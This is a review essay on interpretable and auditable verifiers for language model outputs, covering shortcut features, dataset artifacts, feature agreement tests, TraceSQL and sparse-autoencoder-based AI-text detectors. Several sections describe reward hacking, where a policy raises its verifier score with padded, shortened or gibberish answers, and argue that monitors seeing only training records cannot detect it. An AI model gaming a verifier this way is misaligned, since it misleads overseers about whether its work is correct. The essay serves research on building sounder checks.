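# Auditable and interpretable verifiers for language model outputs, and whether readable features protect against shortcuts

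## Verifiers, shortcuts and traces of dataset construction

A verifier is a program or model that takes a task and a language model's output and returns a score or a verdict, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a summary matches its source, or whether an essay looks machine-written. Developers need verifiers because language models produce far more text than people can check. Many verifiers are neural networks that return a number without a reason for it. Some researchers therefore build verifiers whose inputs are named features, meaning measured properties of the output or its context, such as the length of an answer or the share of its claims that a source supports. They hope that a reviewer who can read the features will notice when a verifier relies on the wrong one and remove that feature.

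### Uses and kinds of verifier

Verifiers can help choose among candidate answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem. A second model estimated the probability that each solution was correct, and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. This helped about as much as making the original model thirty times larger. Verifiers can also help choose among candidate actions at each step of a longer task. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), the success rate on TauBench, a test for AI agents, rose from 48.7% to 55.7% as the number of candidates compared per step grew from one to nine.

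Verifiers also filter outputs. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes a tool that searches blockchain programs for flaws. Removing the tool's verifier raised the false positive rate from 49.12% to 86.16%. But with a different underlying model, including the verifier also reduced the share of real flaws the tool caught, from 92.45% to 78.92%. Other verifiers flag suspect outputs for a person to look at.

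The most demanding use of a verifier is as a reward in reinforcement learning, because training on its scores changes the outputs it must score next. Developers let a language model (the policy) write many answers, score them with the verifier, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The same verifier can also grade finished models, where its scores don't affect the outputs, and *CompassVerifier* (2025) presents one built for both uses.

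Rule-based checkers compare a final answer with a known one, or run a program against tests. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the ideal checker as deterministic, reproducible and tied to an external criterion. In mathematics, rule-based checkers seldom accept a wrong answer but often reject a right one. For example, a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the known answer is "3 hours". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but that they accepted only 78% of the correct answers on one hard dataset.

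When no fixed rule can check an output, developers use models. A learned reward model is trained on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and it gives each new answer a single score. A language-model judge is a general model prompted to assess an output. A rubric is a list of written, weighted criteria for scoring an output, and a judge usually applies each criterion. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts rubrics with the opaque single score of a reward model.

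Hallucination detectors look for fluent statements that are false or that the source does not support. The sixteen methods in *OpenHalDet* (2026) each give a response a risk score. Detectors of machine-written text differ from other verifiers because they assess who wrote a text rather than whether it is right, but they belong here because people act on their results. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) mentions student essays, peer reviews and job applications, where the writer may have a reason to evade the detector.

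### How a readable verifier computes a score

A readable verifier is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). If a weight is positive, increasing its feature raises the score.

A hypothetical verifier checks answers about when a bridge opened, using a passage that dates the opening to 1932. It has two features: the number of words in the answer, and a date check that equals 1 if every date in the answer appears in the passage and 0 otherwise. After training, it has a constant of 2, a weight of −0.5 for each word and a weight of +1 for the date check.

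| Answer | Words | Date check | z | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "1923" | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| "It opened to traffic in March 1932, after eight years of work" | 12 | 1 | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| The same sentence with 1923 | 12 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.02 |

A wrong date on its own scores much higher than a correct sentence. A reader can work out why, but not from the weights alone. The −0.5 weight looks smaller than the +1 weight, but it applies to every word, so eleven extra words lower the score by 5.5 points, while a correct date raises it by only one. For this reason, analysts often put all features on a common scale before comparing weights.

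A feature is fully interpretable if a person can read and apply its definition and its values match that definition. Word count meets both conditions. *Supported by the passage* is a clear phrase, but if a language model assigns the values badly, the feature measures something else. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) warns of this problem and recommends validating the extraction of features separately from the accuracy of the final verdict. Auditability is a stronger requirement than interpretability. A verifier is auditable if its builders enable an outsider to trace a verdict to its inputs, test those inputs and contest them.

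### Two routes to harm

The weight on word count is a shortcut, meaning that it relies on a property that predicts the label in the available data but has no bearing on what the verifier should judge. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by their effect, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Shortcuts do harm in two ways.

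On the first route, the verifier learns the shortcut from its training data. If the correct answers in that data are short and the wrong ones long, even a correct fitting procedure will put a negative weight on length. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HaluEval, a widely used collection of question-answering examples, correct answers average 2.3 words and hallucinated ones 11.2. A verifier with this shortcut passes any test drawn from the same collection but then rejects correct answers written in full sentences. *VERDI* (2026) studied a seven-feature logistic regression that estimates how far to trust a judge's verdict. Surface features did well on in-house data but did not transfer. Larger learned verifiers have the problem too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that reward models and language-model judges both favour long or vague answers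 more than people do.

On the second route, a policy or a person finds a property that the verifier rewards and gives answers that property. The bridge verifier gives a higher score for every word dropped, so training a policy against it pushes answers towards a single word. Someone who has read the weights can shorten answers by hand for the same gain. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its score without improving what the score stands for, or while making it worse. For example, if a verifier accepts 60% of a policy's answers and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are both accepted and correct. If acceptance rises to 80% but 40% of accepted answers are now wrong, that figure falls to 48%, while the reward curve shows only the rise in acceptance. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition under which correctness falls,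 which is that the loss from the growing wrong share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance.

Selecting among candidate solutions can exploit a verifier's errors even without training the policy. Cobbe et al. found that choosing from more candidates improved performance up to about 400 per problem, then reduced it. They attributed the decline to the search finding wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. They also suspected that their verifiers often relied on "relatively coarse heuristics".

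The two routes often combine. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that longer answers are overrepresented among those annotators chose in preference data, that reward models learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and that training against those models greatly amplifies a slight initial skew. But the second route can occur without the first. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small verifier, which improved its accuracy on a fixed test set, then used it as a reward. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward rose sharply while the policy's accuracy, as GPT-4o judged it, fell. The policy had begun to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish. The verifier is very unlikely to have learned from any dataset that a brace answers a mathematics problem. More likely, the policy had reached inputs on which the verifier's behaviour was arbitrary, a problem that testing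 accuracy on ordinary answers does not reveal.

A policy does not exploit every flaw in its verifier. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) distinguishes random noise, which averages out, from a flaw in a test suite that rewards a particular wrong program every time. Yet in its experiment, a small model trained on 250 programming tasks with such flaws did not produce the rewarded wrong programs more often. Small models and short training runs may miss flaws that a stronger policy would find.

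### Traces of construction and natural correlations

HaluEval's correct answers are short because of how the dataset was assembled. A construction-derived feature is one that predicts the label only because of how the dataset's good and bad examples were produced. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that works as a test. A feature is an artifact if it correlates with the label in the collected data but would not in an ideal sample of the real task, where careful experts label the sort of cases the system will meet.

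Such traces arise easily when the good and bad examples come from different sources. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, examined a training set whose correct options are passages from real documents and whose wrong options were written by a language model. Any feature that distinguishes machine-written from human-written text therefore also identifies the wrong options.

Other correlations would remain in the ideal sample and still not show whether a given answer is correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) observes that thorough answers tend to be longer and that people often prefer them. Data collection did not create that link, but length is still not evidence of correctness, and a policy can lengthen an answer by padding it. Negation is a less clear case. Namjoo and colleagues found that negation words help to separate true from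 false answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, but they add that "no, that is a myth" is often the appropriate reply to a question about a myth.

Researchers disagree about which correlations are spurious. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that for complex language tasks every simple correlation between a feature and a label is, since even the word "amazing" is not reliable evidence of a reviewer's opinion until one has ruled out sarcasm and negation. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that people need such defaults when context is missing, and that a dataset with every correlation balanced away has nothing left to learn from. A verifier should be able to drop a feature that comes from how the dataset was built without performing worse on the real task, however much its benchmark score falls. Dropping a natural correlate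 such as "amazing" may reduce real accuracy, but keeping it leaves something for a policy to exploit.

### Measuring what a feature contributes

The standard measure of how well a verifier separates correct answers from wrong ones is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. The table above has two correct and two wrong answers, which make four correct-wrong pairs. The correct answer scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. With only the first and last rows, the short correct answer and the long wrong one, the AUROC is 1. A dataset like HaluEval can give a bad verifier a very high AUROC in the same way.

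One safeguard is a surface-only baseline, a simple classifier that receives only properties such as length or negation. If it does nearly as well as the verifier, the verifier's score is weak evidence that the verifier assesses meaning. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) flags any hallucination detector whose AUROC comes within 0.05 of a text-only baseline on the same data.

In an ablation, by contrast, the analyst removes or blanks a feature and measures what changes. In the bridge example, blanking the word count raises the AUROC on the four answers from 0.75 to 1, because only the date check is left. On data where the short answers are the correct ones, the same ablation could lower the AUROC. An ablation therefore measures how much the verifier's performance on a given dataset depends on a feature, but it cannot by itself show whether that dependence is legitimate.

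When features overlap, removing them one at a time can understate their combined effect. On TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues found that dropping the count of negation words lowered the AUROC by 0.074 and dropping the feature for answers that open with a negation lowered it by 0.001, but dropping the whole negation group lowered it by 0.123. When only one feature was removed, the other still supplied some of the same information. Analysts therefore use feature blocks, which are named groups of features that measure the same kind of thing and can be removed together. A proxy feature is one that carries the same information as a removed feature and can replace it. If the bridge verifier also counted characters, deleting the word count and refitting the weights would mostly move the penalty from words to characters.

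### Four claims about a readable verifier

The case for readable verifiers combines four claims, and each can hold while the next one fails.

1. The shortcut is visible. Some feature in the verifier corresponds to it, under a name and definition that a person can read.
2. A reviewer recognises it as a shortcut. A penalty on word count might pass for a reasonable taste for concise answers, particularly with someone who has not seen how the training data came about.
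3. The developers can remove it, which means that no proxy feature takes over its work and that the verifier still does its job without it.
4. The verifier then holds up under pressure, when a policy trains against it or a person tries to get past it.

A dataset can contain a shortcut that a model trained on it does not use. A classifier with five surface features could tell Xin's correct options from the wrong ones slightly better than chance, but a policy trained on that data relied on those features no more than a policy trained on a version without the shortcut. Each condition was run only once, for sixty training steps, so the result rules out only a shortcut that is easy to learn.

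The fourth claim is the hardest to check, because the training record does not show whether the verifier accepted wrong answers. Moya and colleagues prove this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer. Its verdicts are the same whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record of prompts, answers, rewards and parameters. No monitor that sees only this record can tell the two cases apart. Doing so requires outside knowledge of correctness, for instance from auditing a sample of accepted answers. A reviewer who sees that the verifier gives weight to word count, and knows that brevity does not make a date right, has a little of that knowledge, but not enough to identify which accepted answers are wrong.

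## What makes a verifier auditable

An outsider can trace, test and contest a verdict only if the verifier has five properties. Different people must apply its feature definitions in the same way. The features must do more than restate the verdict. The final calculation must split into parts that add up to the verifier's output, each feature value must come with the evidence behind it, and a second run must give the same result. Each property has its own test, but none of these tests checks for shortcuts, so the word count in the bridge verifier could pass them all.

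### Definitions that people apply in the same way

A definition is readable in a useful sense if two people who know nothing else mark the same texts. Counting how often they agree overstates this for rare features. Suppose two raters decide which of 100 answers cite a source. Each says yes to ten answers, but they pick the same answer only four times. They still agree on 88 answers, because both say no to 84. Two people who each said yes to a random tenth of the answers would agree on about 82 of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond that level:

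κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two raters, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, use kappa to decide which features to include in a classifier. In their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), one language model reads pairs of similar texts with opposite labels and proposes a feature that would explain the difference. Two other models then separately apply the feature's written definition to the same texts. LFD drops the feature if their kappa is below 0.70, which is close to a conventional threshold for substantial agreement. The comparison method, the text bottleneck model (TBM), uses a single model to both propose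 and apply the features.

The threshold also limits how often the raters can be wrong. If each rater errs on a share η of the texts, equally often in both directions and independently of the other, kappa cannot exceed (1 − 2η)². A kappa of 0.70 therefore implies an error rate of at most about 8%. But two language models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, in which case they can reach the same kappa with a higher error rate.

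Wang and colleagues therefore recruited 194 people for two tasks, detecting sarcasm and recognising news about science and technology. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. The table gives the average agreement (kappa) between pairs of people, and between the majority answer and the language model that supplied the feature values.

| Task | Raters compared | LFD | TBM |
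|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Person and person | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | People and model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology news | Person and person | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Science and technology news | People and model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

When people applied the definitions, agreement came close to the threshold for LFD and fell well short for TBM. A reviewer who applies a TBM definition to a disputed text will often get a different value from the one the classifier used. Some of LFD's features raise its averages because they are text patterns that a program matches exactly, so any two runs agree perfectly. On the news task, five features required reading comprehension and had enough human ratings for a comparison. Average kappa on these was 0.75 between the two language models but only 0.39 between people, so measuring agreement between models can't replace measuring it between people.

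*SAE-Audit* (2026) applied a similar test to features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from inside a neural network and a language model had named. It gave a second model only a feature's name and asked that model to pick out the passages in which the feature was active. When these included passages where the feature was weakly active, 25% of the features passed.

### Features that do more than restate the label

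A verifier whose only feature is "the answer is correct" would be clearly defined but would not explain why an answer is correct. Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a limit on how closely a feature may track the label. They measure this with the correlation between the feature's values and the labels, which is 0 if the two have no linear relation and 1 or −1 if they match or oppose each other exactly. One TBM feature, "mention of athlete or sports team", had a correlation of 0.94 with the label in a task of recognising sports news. That feature alone reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 97.2%, compared with 98.0% for TBM's full set of features. In effect, the language model had already classified the articles when it assigned the feature's values.

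LFD's strongest correlation on any of ten tasks was 0.59, even with the limit switched off. This is partly because LFD rejects features that add no accuracy, and once it has accepted a feature that nearly repeats the label, another of the same kind adds none. Another 38 people rated how much each feature gave away the answer, and LFD did better on all ten tasks. TBM's sarcasm features "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony" received the lowest possible rating.

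A classifier can have readable features and do badly on this test. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, the most heavily weighted feature for sorting news into four topics begins "Contains sports-specific terminology". Wang and colleagues use almost the same words in their example of a feature that explains nothing.

Neither agreement between raters nor correlation with the label can distinguish a shortcut from a good feature. Word count is the same for every rater. In HaluEval, where correct answers are much shorter, word count might correlate strongly enough with the label to be rejected, but a weaker trace of dataset construction would pass. LFD's feature with the correlation of 0.59 was a text pattern for a "standard bio template" in loan applications. Any two raters would find the template in the same places, and it does not paraphrase the label. Judging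 whether it has any bearing on the loan requires knowing how people came to write the applications.

### Contributions that add up

In a logistic regression, a reviewer can add the contributions to the constant and check that the total, z, produces the reported score.

*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* builds such a classifier from features that a language model writes. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes ten yes-or-no features and marks whether each sample has them, and a logistic regression learns the weights. Haiku then gets feedback on which samples the classifier got wrong, how often each feature occurs in each class and how much accuracy each feature adds. It keeps the useful features and replaces the others, for up to 15 rounds.

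On a dataset of home equity credit lines, this process produced thresholds that a loan officer can check against a credit report. A revolving debt burden above 40 has a weight of 0.652, and a history of trades insolvent for more than 60 days has a weight of 0.285. If both count towards "at risk", as they do in the paper's sample explanation, they add 0.937 to z and multiply the odds of that verdict by about 2.6. But the paper's table omits the signs of the weights and the constant, so a reader cannot recompute a verdict from it.

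The feature-based classifier was correct on 69.0% of credit applicants. The same language model, when asked directly for a verdict, was correct on 50.7%, because it called 81% of a balanced test set risky. On news topics, direct verdicts were more accurate, at 89.7% compared with 81.3% for the feature-based classifier. According to the paper, the readable features exposed the bias in the credit verdicts, but counting the verdicts in each class would reveal it in any classifier, even an opaque one.

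Some models produce a score that a person can add up by hand. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives a scoring system that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests gets one point for age and one for the arrests, and a total of two points corresponds to a risk of 73.1%. One point corresponds to 50.0% and zero to 26.9%.

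Decision trees have no fixed weight for each feature, so analysts often explain their scores with a method called SHAP, which divides the difference between a score and the model's average score among the features. A feature's share depends on the values of the other features, so a reader cannot assume it will be the same in another case.

### Evidence for each value, and repeatable runs

The sum can be exact even when the values in it are wrong. A reader can check a word count against the answer itself, but when a language model supplies the value, developers have to make it record its reasons. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) does this for models that look for security flaws in code. The model fills in separate fields for the operations on each path through a program and the changes they cause, instead of writing free prose. In one example, the model wrongly assumed that a function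 released an object. The mistake appeared as a single false entry, a change from "allocated" to "freed", which a checker could test. The checker can also compare the final verdict with the entries.

A record may still cite evidence that played no part in the verdict. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests for this by rerunning the classifier with only the cited evidence, to see whether it is sufficient for the verdict, and again with that evidence removed, to see whether it was necessary. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (2026) warns that links to evidence can be wrong and that developers should measure the links' accuracy rather than assume it.

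A simpler test is to repeat the computation and check that the values match. Pattern matching and parsing give the same values every time. Prompted language models are less stable, and *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) notes that small changes to a prompt's wording can change their output. An auditor therefore needs the exact prompt, model version and settings, and may be unable to recompute old values if the provider withdraws the model.

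The choice of features is harder to repeat than the scoring. When Wang and colleagues retrained LFD's final classifier on the same features with five random seeds, its balanced accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. They did not rerun the feature search, which takes more resources, so it is unclear whether a second search would find similar features.

### TraceSQL, a readable verifier for database queries

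*TraceSQL* (Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these ideas to text-to-SQL systems, which translate everyday questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query can run without error and still answer the wrong question, and once the system is in use there is usually no known answer for comparison. TraceSQL uses the question, the database description and the query itself to estimate the probability that the query is right.

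TraceSQL takes its training data from work on an earlier, opaque verifier. In *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026) had one language model write 32 queries for each question in BIRD, a widely used text-to-SQL benchmark. They labelled a query correct if it returned the same result as the benchmark's reference query. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to return a single probability that a query is correct. For TraceSQL, Shukla and colleagues took one correct and one incorrect query for each of 1,000 questions and described each of these 2,000 queries with 67 features in five blocks.

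| Feature block | Features | What the features record | Source of the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 10 | Whether the question is clear, for example about the time period | GPT-4o |
| Question planning | 5 | Whether the query provides the grouping, ordering and output that the question needs | GPT-4o |
| Pair analysis | 32 | Whether the database description supports the tables, joins and terms in the query | GPT-5.2 |
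| SQL structure | 10 | Whether the query contains a given construct | A parser |
| Intent alignment | 10 | Whether the query matches the requested metric, filters and ranking | GPT-4o |

An automated search tried 4,228 configurations and selected a classifier made of seven decision trees with at most six leaves each. A tree with six leaves has five splits, so the classifier has at most 35 splits, can use at most 35 of its 67 features, and could be printed on a page.

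On 1,521 queries to 11 databases that were not in the training data, TraceSQL reached an AUROC of 64.48% and the 7B model reached 58.26%. Both figures are closer to random guessing (50%) than to a perfect ranking (100%). TraceSQL also rejected about 40% of the benchmark's reference queries, slightly more than the 7B model did.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of readability. TraceSQL uses GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, which are far more capable than a 7B model, and the paper does not report how well either performs when prompted for a verdict directly. Tritto and colleagues also designed their model for a different task, choosing among rival queries for the same question, where it raised the share of correct answers on BIRD from 63.9% to 68.9%.

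#### Why the leading features invite suspicion

Shukla and colleagues tested how much the trees rely on each feature by shuffling its values among the candidates, one feature at a time, and measuring how far the AUROC fell. The three largest drops came from SQL-structure features: DISTINCT (0.0344), which removes duplicate rows; LIMIT (0.0335), which caps the number of rows; and aggregation (0.0327), such as a count or a total. The next largest drop (0.0317) came from "Additional Grounding Check", a judgement by GPT-5.2. Shukla and colleagues conclude that the verifier combines evidence about the query's structure with evidence about its meaning.

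A less favorable explanation also fits the ranking, because the three leading features record only whether a construct occurs in the query, not whether the question calls for it. In a table of transactions, one client can appear in several rows, so counting clients requires COUNT(DISTINCT client), while counting transactions does not. DISTINCT by itself is therefore no evidence that a query is right or wrong.

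It could still predict the label, because the label depends on a reference query that may be wrong. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in a subset of BIRD. For one text-to-SQL system, correcting only the reference query changed the result from wrong to right in 12 examples. In five of these, the annotators had left a necessary DISTINCT out of a COUNT. *MCI-SQL* (2026) reports the same kind of omission, and *SALUS* (2026) describes a reference query that uses LIMIT 1 to return only one account when several fit the question. A verifier that trains on enough such cases will learn to distrust correct queries. These audits covered BIRD's development set, but TraceSQL's training examples come from BIRD's training set, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

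The features might also reflect the habits of the model that wrote the queries. If it often adds DISTINCT where the question does not need it, the word does help predict errors, but perhaps only for that model. Differences in difficulty between questions are a less likely explanation, because each question contributes one correct and one incorrect query. The trees may also use DISTINCT legitimately, by combining it with a feature that records whether the query has the operations the question needs. The reported importances are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they give the size of each feature's effect but not its direction.

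It would help to run an ablation that removes all ten SQL-structure features and refits the trees, or to train on those ten alone as a surface-only baseline. Shukla and colleagues report neither. They do count how many features from each block rank among the ten most important (five record SQL structure), but they warn against reading this count as an ablation. The shuffling test may also understate the SQL-structure block's influence because some of its features overlap. The ORDER BY and LIMIT features, for example, have a correlation of 0.887 in the training data.

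#### Opacity further upstream

All 57 features outside the SQL-structure block come from judgements by GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. A reviewer can see that a query passed the ranking check and can read the stated rationale, but cannot see how the model reached that result. Some of these features also come close to restating the label. The intent-alignment block includes GPT-4o's overall score for how well the query fits the question and its decision to accept the query or intervene. "Additional Grounding Check", which has the largest average share of the score under SHAP, records whether any other problem makes the question and query unreliable. Wang and colleagues object to TBM on the same grounds, calling its features sub-classifications "each as opaque as the original label". Shukla and colleagues give no agreement figures to show that a person or another model would fill in the same values.

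TraceSQL includes an example of a traced error in which the question is who the top three drivers were in the 2017 Chinese Grand Prix and how many points each received. The candidate query selects the race, sorts by points and keeps three rows. Its result does not match the reference, yet TraceSQL gives it a 0.572 probability of being correct. The record explains this score well, since it shows that GPT-5.2 found support for the tables and joins, and that GPT-4o gave the query a perfect alignment score and accepted it. But the record does not show what is wrong with the query, or whether the fault lies in the reference.

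### Whether openness is enough

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can read from the start instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. Such an explanation is a second model that imitates the first. If the second model matched the first everywhere, it could replace it, so an explanation that is still needed alongside the original must be wrong somewhere. The second model can also make the same predictions for different reasons. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race.

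Rudin also denies that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In a project on power failures in New York, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. But reading the models revealed errors in the data and false assumptions about it, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

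Text has no such ready-made features, and the loss in accuracy can be large. Across the ten tasks that Wang and colleagues tested, LFD averaged 70.8% balanced accuracy, against 79.0% for an opaque classifier that used unnamed numerical features. On deceptive reviews LFD scored 60.0% against 87.0%, though on loan applications it led by 77.5% to 71.5%. Rudin's main proposal, a ban on black boxes wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, would therefore not affect many text classifiers. Under a weaker proposal, developers of black boxes would also have to report the accuracy of readable models, so users could at least see how much accuracy they would lose by choosing a readable one.

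A neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin writes that with an interpretable model this shortcut "would never have gone unnoticed". Experiments can test whether reviewers of interpretable models notice such shortcuts. TraceSQL gives some reason to doubt that they do, because three suspicious features topped its published ranking and its developers took them as a sign of varied evidence.

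*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) extends the argument for built-in readability to language models. It argues that auditors need readable content while the model is still computing, because an explanation recovered later comes too late to stop an unsafe output.

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) reject openness as the decisive condition for deployment. They consider it unnecessary when people can independently check an opaque system's outputs, and insufficient when other safeguards are missing. They point out that nobody demands a theory of how a surgeon thinks, but surgeons face exams, monitoring, liability and the possible loss of their licence. They propose six conditions for each use of a system: a defined domain, independent checks, monitoring after release, a responsible party, a way to contest decisions and a procedure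 for withdrawal. Each condition scores 0 or 1, and the overall score is the lowest of the six, so meeting one condition cannot make up for failing another.

Some of their evidence does not apply to the kind of model that Rudin recommends. They cite a clinical study that found a 53-percentage-point gap between detecting hazard information inside a language model and the model's output behaviour. That is a problem with interpreting an opaque network after training, whereas a developer who finds a bad weight in a logistic regression can change it directly.

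Their argument about domains does apply. TraceSQL accepted 75.5% of the reference queries for a financial database but only 29.7% for one about debit cards. Testing easily reveals this gap, which would be hard to predict from the trees. But independent checks are often scarce for language model outputs. A hospital can follow up the patients whom an opaque tool has diagnosed, while a company that filters millions of summaries may have little evidence beyond the verifier's own score. This strengthens the case for a verifier that people can read.

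The two sides disagree most directly about how people can contest a decision. Konrad and colleagues think people can contest an opaque system's decisions, for example by using counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision. A lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had $1,000 less debt. Rudin finds these explanations inadequate, partly because the smallest sufficient change may differ from person to person, and partly because they don't help people account for facts that the model leaves out. For example, COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that. If they could read the model, they would see the omission and could allow for it.

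## Verifiers built on features extracted from a neural network

Rudin's case for readable models is strongest when the data comes with meaningful features, but text doesn't come with any. People or language models can write features for text, but these may miss whatever an opaque model has learned to use. Some researchers so take features from inside a network and name them afterwards. Reviewers rely on these names to understand what the verifier uses, so each name has to describe its feature accurately.

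### How a sparse autoencoder produces features

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations, which change from layer to layer. These numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which almost every entry is zero. Researchers hope each nonzero entry, or feature, stands for a single concept.

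The encoder computes the features h from the activations x, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from h:

h = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights and constants, and σ is often a function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their strength. Training minimises the loss

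L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the sizes of all the feature values, which penalizes using many features at once.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, (3, 4), and the decoder has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features can rebuild the activation exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. The third can do so alone with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore tends to give a frequent pattern its own feature. But the loss doesn't measure meaning, so a feature can be useful for reconstruction without matching any concept people have a word for.

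### From an opaque detector to named features

Dugan and colleagues use such features to turn an opaque detector of machine-written text into a logistic regression:

1. They fine-tune Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, to tell human from machine-written text. The training data, from a shared task at the COLING conference, has about 610,000 documents.
2. They take existing autoencoders for Gemma and train them further on the detector's activations at four layers.
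3. For each document, they record the highest value that each feature reaches on any token.
4. For each feature, another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reads snippets from ten documents, grouped by how strongly the feature responds and with the active words highlighted. It writes a description of at most 20 words.
5. Gemini then gets the description and 50 documents, and guesses how strongly the feature responds to each. The description's score is the rank correlation between the guesses and the truth, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.
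6. They drop the features whose descriptions score below 0.7.
7. They fit a logistic regression to the rest, with a penalty on the size of the weights that sets many of them to zero.

The system explains a verdict by listing the features that contributed most, with their descriptions. Most earlier classifiers of this kind used every feature, even those whose descriptions fitted badly. The score in step 5 is limited, though, because it measures what Gemini can predict from its own description. Wang and colleagues found that two language models agreed far more often than people did on features that require reading comprehension.

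Dugan and colleagues also built two versions from the original Gemma, without fine-tuning it as a detector. One uses the existing autoencoders unchanged, and the other first trains them to reconstruct Gemma's activations on the detection texts. In both, only the final regression learns from the labels marking texts as human or machine. The table gives the AUROC with all features and, after the slash, with only those above the 0.7 threshold. The last three columns show results on collections that differ from the training data. Gram2vec is a set of more than 930 hand-built linguistic features, such as punctuation marks and parts of speech.

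| Detector | Similar to training data | COLING devtest | COLING test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gram2vec | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Features of the fine-tuned detector | 0.995 / 0.992 | 0.910 / 0.911 | 0.831 / 0.824 | 0.917 / 0.920 |
| Features of original Gemma, existing autoencoders | 0.971 / 0.952 | 0.962 / 0.938 | 0.942 / 0.882 | 0.952 / 0.930 |
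| Features of original Gemma, further-trained autoencoders | 0.978 / 0.969 | 0.967 / 0.968 | 0.959 / 0.953 | 0.953 / 0.945 |

On familiar data, the readable version of the neural detector performs nearly as well as the original and far better than gram2vec, and the threshold barely reduces its performance. On unfamiliar data, it gets worse along with the detector, so making a network's features readable does not fix what the network has learned badly.

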